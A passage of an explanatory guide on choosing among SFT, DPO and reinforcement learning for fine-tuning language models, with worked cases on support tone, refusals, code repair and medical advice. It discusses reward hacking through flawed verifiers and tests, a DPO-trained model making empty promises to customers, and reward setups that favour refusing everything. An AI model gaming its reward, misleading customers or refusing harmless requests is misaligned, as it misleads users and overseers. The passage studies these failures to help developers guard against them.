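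Only Micius-Flash comes close to avoiding reinforcement learning, since its developers made all four specialists with SFT. According to Lambert and Timbers, DeepSeek's V3.2 had six specialists trained with reinforcement learning, followed by one mixed run. V4 dropped the mixed run but had more than ten specialists, each trained with GRPO. So although Kili Technology described V4 as replacing reinforcement learning, it probably needed more separate reinforcement learning runs than V3.2.

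## Which properties of a task should decide the method

A large lab's training recipe depends partly on its staff and software, so a developer with one task should choose a method based on the task. The developer should first find out whether the task needs training at all. Microsoft's April guide to its Foundry service (Microsoft, 2026) recommends testing the model on 10 to 100 examples and making the prompt as good as possible before any fine-tuning.

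Changing the software around a model, rather than the model itself, can also improve results a lot. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of C3 AI, a software company whose in-house programming system doesn't appear in public training data. A model that could look up the relevant documents passed only 11% of the company's coding tests. Agents and tools raised that to about 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes, so there was still a reason to train.

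If a prompt works but is very long, or the model sometimes ignores it, SFT is usually the next thing to try. Microsoft tells customers to start with SFT for most projects and says that many teams use hundreds to thousands of examples. SFT suits tasks where somebody can write the right response and there are few other good ones. The choice between preference tuning and reinforcement learning matters when imitating examples isn't enough.

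### Can a program check the result?

A dependable check favours reinforcement learning with a verifier. The evidence for this is strong in mathematics and programming, and thin elsewhere.

A verifier's errors matter more when the task is harder. Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If the model solves half the problems, about 5% of the rewarded responses are wrong. If it solves only 5% of them, 51% of the rewarded responses are wrong. Training can still work if the errors are random, because a correct answer earns the reward 90% of the time and a wrong one 5%. But if the wrong answers that pass share a feature, the model can learn to produce more of them. A developer should therefore read a sample of passing responses before training, especially on hard problems.

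Lucky guesses cause similar trouble. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* advises making a task "guess-proof", for example by turning multiple-choice questions into open ones.

If a program can't check the output, the reward has to come from people's preferences or a judge model. OpenAI says that reinforcement fine-tuning, its name for reinforcement learning on a customer's task, can work only if experts agree on the ideal output. A simple way to test this is to have two experts separately score the same 50 responses. If they often disagree, the developer should settle the criteria before choosing an algorithm.

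### What the model can already do

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If every attempt in a group fails, the model has nothing to learn from, which is why a model with a 0% success rate won't improve this way, as OpenAI warns customers. But a few failures don't show that the rate is zero. A model that fails 16 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 17%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 1% at the same level takes about 300 failures in a row.

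When successes really are that rare, worked solutions from people or a stronger model are a better starting point. The developer can use them for SFT or for self-distillation fine-tuning, a newer method in which demonstrations guide the model while it learns from its own responses. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 42.9% on a tool-use test before training, 63.2% after SFT and 70.6% after self-distillation. These results cover only one small model on one test, but they make self-distillation worth including in a pilot.

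DPO similarly depends on whether the existing pairs resemble what the model now writes. If they don't, Thinking Machines Lab's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* recommends either a light round of SFT first or new pairs from the model itself. A rough check is to compare the per-token probability the model gives the chosen responses with the probability it gives its own. A large gap suggests poor coverage and favours fresh samples, whether for DPO or reinforcement learning.

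The controlled comparisons support this for models of up to 11 billion parameters. Delta learning is an exception, so a mismatch is a reason to test old pairs against new ones rather than discard the old ones.

### A change of manner or a search for solutions

According to Lambert's RLHF Book, SFT teaches format and basic instruction following, preference tuning mostly adjusts style, and RLVR improves performance on tasks where answers can be checked. Microsoft recommends SFT when there are few ways to reach a good result and reinforcement learning when there are many.

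Reinforcement learning can reward a model for finding an approach that nobody demonstrated. A model may need such an approach to repair a program, but sounding less stiff doesn't require one.

This is a sensible default, but it rests mostly on experience. Reinforcement learning can change style too, and in experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues it changed style far more than offline DPO did. The argument against using it for a simple change of style is that a few hundred examples may achieve the same result with much less effort.

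### Cost and the risk of an exploited reward

A reinforcement learning run of 500 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses to each, produces 256,000 responses. Checking them takes about 71 hours at one second each, or nearly 43,000 hours if each needs a ten-minute test suite. A doctor who spent three minutes reading each response would need 12,800 hours, so having a person score every response is impractical for a run this size.

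When samples take a long time to generate or test, good options are using DPO, or collecting fewer samples and training on each more than once. With eight updates on each batch, as in one of Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, the ten-minute tests would take about 5,300 hours, though such heavy reuse may not work on a real task. Semi-online DPO also helps with slow tests, because the developer can generate a large batch and run all its tests in parallel while training continues on the previous one.

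How far to train a model and how much independent testing to do should depend on the harm an exploited reward could cause. A story-writing model that pads its answers is annoying, but an agent that changes customer records without looking them up could do real damage. For such agents, Microsoft suggests rewarding required intermediate steps, such as looking up a record before changing it, as well as the final result. It also tells developers to read outputs throughout training and to suspect reward hacking if scores rise while visible quality falls.

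When the stakes are high, a verifier with hidden tests is a better choice than a learned judge, and a short run is better than a long one. DPO is not clearly better than reinforcement learning in these cases. It stays closer to responses somebody has read, but it also overoptimises, and likelihood displacement can make it undo the behaviour it is meant to teach.

### Changing criteria and neighbouring stages

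A rule that changes every month belongs in the prompt or in a document the model looks up. If the rule is stable but its importance relative to other goals changes, separate rewards are easier to adjust than the labels on DPO pairs. This advice is based on the obvious difference in maintenance work rather than on experiments that measured it.

The base model will also change, and Microsoft warns that customers may have to repeat fine-tuning when an updated one comes out. Prompts, tests, rubrics and the reasons behind preference labels carry over to the next model, but tuned weights usually don't. Preference pairs generated with the old model may also be out of date.

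Other training stages can reverse a result. In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe an SFT model from their work on Olmo 3 that scored lower than another but ended up much better after both went through DPO. A team that picked the SFT model with the best score would have discarded the better starting point. The slides give no numbers, so it is unclear how often this happens. Still, it makes sense to judge a stage by the final model, which is easy to do.

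Narrow training can also damage abilities that a later stage won't restore. Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, began with commercial models and fairly simple fine-tuning. The models improved on the target tasks but got worse at others. One remedy is to mix in data for those other abilities. Lanchantin and colleagues' results with mathematics and chat suggest that this works better than training on one task after another.

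### The tone of customer-support replies

Suppose a shop wants warmer replies from a model that can already write them, and people can easily compare two versions. The shop should first try a better prompt, then SFT on a few hundred good replies if the tone is still inconsistent. Reinforcement learning isn't worth the trouble here, though DPO is worth adding when managers can recognise the right tone but can't write it consistently.

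OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) applies DPO to a nearly identical case. It generates 500 pairs of replies for a fictional company, Good Vibes Corp, and uses 400 of the pairs to train GPT-4.1 mini. A judge scores the energy and friendliness of the replies from 0 to 4. The average score was 2.525 before training and 0.45 higher afterward.

GPT-4.1 mini generated both replies in every pair, one with a prompt to be outrageously friendly and the other with a prompt to be terse and impolite. DPO was used to train the model towards the friendly replies, but the guide never scores the friendly prompt itself on the test questions. That prompt would probably have scored at least as well as the trained model, without any training.

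The test is also narrower than it looks. The example code expands ten starting questions into 500 and splits them without shuffling, so 49 of the 50 test questions are variations of a single question about faster shipping.

A higher tone score can hide a change in substance. In reply to a question about faster delivery, the original model's answer is that it depends on the store's policies. The trained model's answer is that there's "a good chance", followed by a request for the order number and a promise to check. If the assistant has no access to orders, training has made its replies friendlier but less honest. A pilot for this task should score accuracy and empty promises separately from warmth.

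The decision would change if the shop cared about the outcome of whole conversations, such as whether customers come back with the same problem. The best tone might then depend on the customer, and online training with a reward model could search for the tone that works best for each one. If the brand changes its voice every season, setting the tone in the prompt is enough.

### Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones

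A developer training a policy to refuse harmful requests has to reduce two kinds of error at once, helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Rewarding the policy for avoiding only one will make the other worse. Even a reward for avoiding both can fail if the training prompts are unbalanced. Suppose the policy earns 1 for refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one, and 90% of the prompts are harmful. Refusing everything then earns 0.9 on average, more than the 0.85 earned by a policy that gets 85% of both kinds right. With equal numbers of each, refusing everything earns 0.5 and the other policy still earns 0.85.

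A capable team should write a policy and train the model on it with deliberative alignment. Half the prompts should be harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. OpenAI's results are the best evidence for this choice, but OpenAI was reporting on its own method, and the results don't show that DPO would have failed.

Developers' guides differ on which method suits safety training. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide lists compliance with safety standards among the uses of DPO, while AWS's *RFT* lists safety under reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model supplies the reward.

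A small team that can't run reinforcement learning should choose DPO, but only with pairs that contrast a clear refusal with clear compliance. For harmless requests, the compliant answer is the chosen one. After training, the team has to measure how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests, because the loss won't show a drop in refusals like the one Razin and colleagues saw.

Two findings would reverse the first choice. One is that the judge disagrees with trained reviewers on borderline requests, because further optimisation against it would then train more of its mistakes into the model. The other is that the product has only a few forbidden subjects and a short prompt and a separate filter already handle them, so the model doesn't need training.

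### Repairing code that has tests

Repairing a program that has tests is the clearest case for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The tests supply a reward, there are many ways to repair the program, and a fix that works is more useful than one that resembles an expert's.

A developer should first run the current model 16 times on each of, say, 200 bugs. Suppose it never fixes 60 of them and always fixes 50. The model can learn from the other 90 straight away with GRPO. The 60 need partial credit, better tools or worked solutions, and the developer can use the 50 to test whether the model loses abilities during training. If the model fixes almost nothing, SFT on successful repairs should come first.

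Then somebody has to read some of the repairs that passed the tests. If one in five of them passed only because the tests missed the bug, training will probably make such repairs more common, and better tests will help more than a better update rule. Mehta and colleagues' two safeguards, hidden tests and no reward for repairs that break old features, are worth copying.

Slow tests are the most likely reason to choose a method other than reinforcement learning. A team with a two-hour test suite could have the model write several repairs for each bug, run the tests overnight, and use DPO on pairs of passing and failing repairs. It should then repeat the process with the updated model. Training the model to imitate only the repairs that passed is even simpler and is worth including in the pilot.

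If better tools already bring the success rate high enough and the response time is acceptable, training can wait. At C3 AI, the success rate was high enough, but responses took two minutes, which was too slow.

### Long medical advice

A program can check a dose or a drug interaction, but it can't check whether two pages of advice are complete, correct and clear to a frightened patient. Judges make mistakes, doctors are expensive, and a model that exploits its reward could hurt someone. OpenAI's guide excludes personalised treatment and diagnosis from the intended uses of its services, so for some products the question of whether they are allowed comes before the choice of method.

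The first version should look up current guidelines, because training isn't a dependable way to keep facts up to date. The next step is SFT on answers that doctors have corrected. After that, the best choice seems to be DPO on pairs of the model's own responses, with doctors choosing the better whole answer. At six minutes per comparison, 2,000 pairs would take 200 hours of doctors' time. Pairs with an obvious difference are safer than near-ties, and a rubric can filter out any pair in which the chosen answer lacks an essential warning.

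This is the least certain of the four decisions. No study has compared doctor-labelled DPO with rubric-based reinforcement learning on the same medical model. Rubric training has produced gains on HealthBench, but Mahmoud and colleagues saw medical answers become more complete and less correct. Correctness matters more than completeness here, so a rubric is risky as the only reward for a long run.

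Rubric-based reinforcement learning would become the better choice if, throughout training, its scores matched the preferences of doctors who compared whole answers without seeing the rubric. It would also be better for a narrower job in which nearly every important point has a definite answer, such as explaining how to take one medicine. If doctors can't agree on which answers are better, neither method has a usable signal, and the product should give less advice and refer more people to a doctor.

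### Running a fair pilot

When two methods look plausible, a developer should compare them on the actual task. Every method should start from the same model, at the size that users will get, and train on the same prompts. Each should get the same number of trial runs for tuning and the same limit on processor-hours, including the hours spent generating responses and training reward models. The comparison should also include the best prompt and plain SFT.

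Published settings are a poor substitute for tuning. OpenAI's guide suggests starting DPO with a β of around 1, but its example uses 0.1, the starting value Thinking Machines Lab recommends.

Comparing GRPO with DPO on old pairs may be enough to choose between those two setups. Adding DPO on fresh responses to the comparison would show whether GRPO's extra components help.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much the results vary between runs. Li found that DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 0.61 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.01 points at 3 billion, although the second figure comes from only two runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, a developer would need about three runs of each method at the smaller size and about 17 at the larger. A team that can afford only three runs should say in advance that it will choose the cheaper method if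 the difference is small.

Training for longer moves a policy further from its starting point, so final scores alone can mislead. The developer should save copies during training, score each one, and measure its KL divergence from the starting model on the same set of prompts. Suppose DPO finishes with a score of 60 at a divergence of 5, and GRPO with 63 at a divergence of 20. If GRPO scored only 58 when its divergence was 5, its lead came from moving further from the starting model, and DPO might have matched it with a longer run or a smaller β.

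Comparing methods at equal KL divergence shows what each achieves with the same amount of change, but a developer shouldn't choose between them on that basis alone. Two policies at the same divergence can differ in how much other ability they've lost, and longer responses tend to increase the total divergence. The developer should also compare each method at its best point, chosen on validation prompts that aren't in the final test.

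The final test must use a different measure from the training reward. New tests and human reviewers should judge code, and people who don't know which model wrote which answer should compare advice. With 400 of these blind comparisons, a win rate of 55% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so it only just differs from a tie. The test should also cover abilities that the training didn't target. If another training stage will follow, the remaining models should go through it before anyone chooses between them.

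Starting with 10 to 100 examples, as Microsoft suggests, is useful for finding a broken grader. But that's too few to rank methods, since a score of 50% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points.

### What developers advise and still offer

The large providers agree on most of this. The advice below comes from OpenAI's guides, Microsoft's documentation, and AWS's page on reinforcement fine-tuning together with AWS's *Customization techniques*:

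| Method | OpenAI | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Format, tone, complex instructions | Most projects, especially tasks with few possible solutions | Style, format, domain knowledge |
| DPO | Subjective preferences, after SFT | Human preferences, after SFT | Human preferences, avoiding unwanted outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | Complex tasks with measurable feedback and some initial success | Tasks with many possible solutions and a clear score | Checkable answers, or subjective quality with a model as judge |

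Microsoft's April guide says reinforcement fine-tuning is "not a fit for style or tone", while AWS recommends RLAIF for tone. Microsoft's guide isn't entirely consistent, because it also lists tone among the things a model can grade during reinforcement fine-tuning. The method can work for tone, as AWS says, but Microsoft is right that most teams should try something simpler.

Some of the advice goes further than the evidence. Microsoft describes DPO as equally effective as RLHF, which is true in some experiments but not others. AWS recommends RLVR for reducing hallucinations, but this works only if the customer penalises wrong answers more than admissions of doubt.

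OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so its advice is now more useful than the service itself. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will stop existing customers from starting new jobs on 6 January 2027. It plans to retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions on 14 January, along with customers' tuned copies, so a copy trained just before the deadline will last little more than a week. Reinforcement fine-tuning supported only o4-mini, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for that model and its tuned versions.

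Other companies still offer the methods. In May 2026, Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available, though customers have to apply for access. AWS supports SFT, DPO, RLVR and RLAIF on open models in SageMaker AI (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). It also added Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b to reinforcement fine-tuning in Bedrock, a separate service (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026).

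Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker supports open models from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, and Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers SFT and reinforcement learning on Qwen, GLM and Kimi models. Customers of both services write their own training loop, so they can compare several methods. Because the weights are open, they can also keep the trained model if a provider closes its service.
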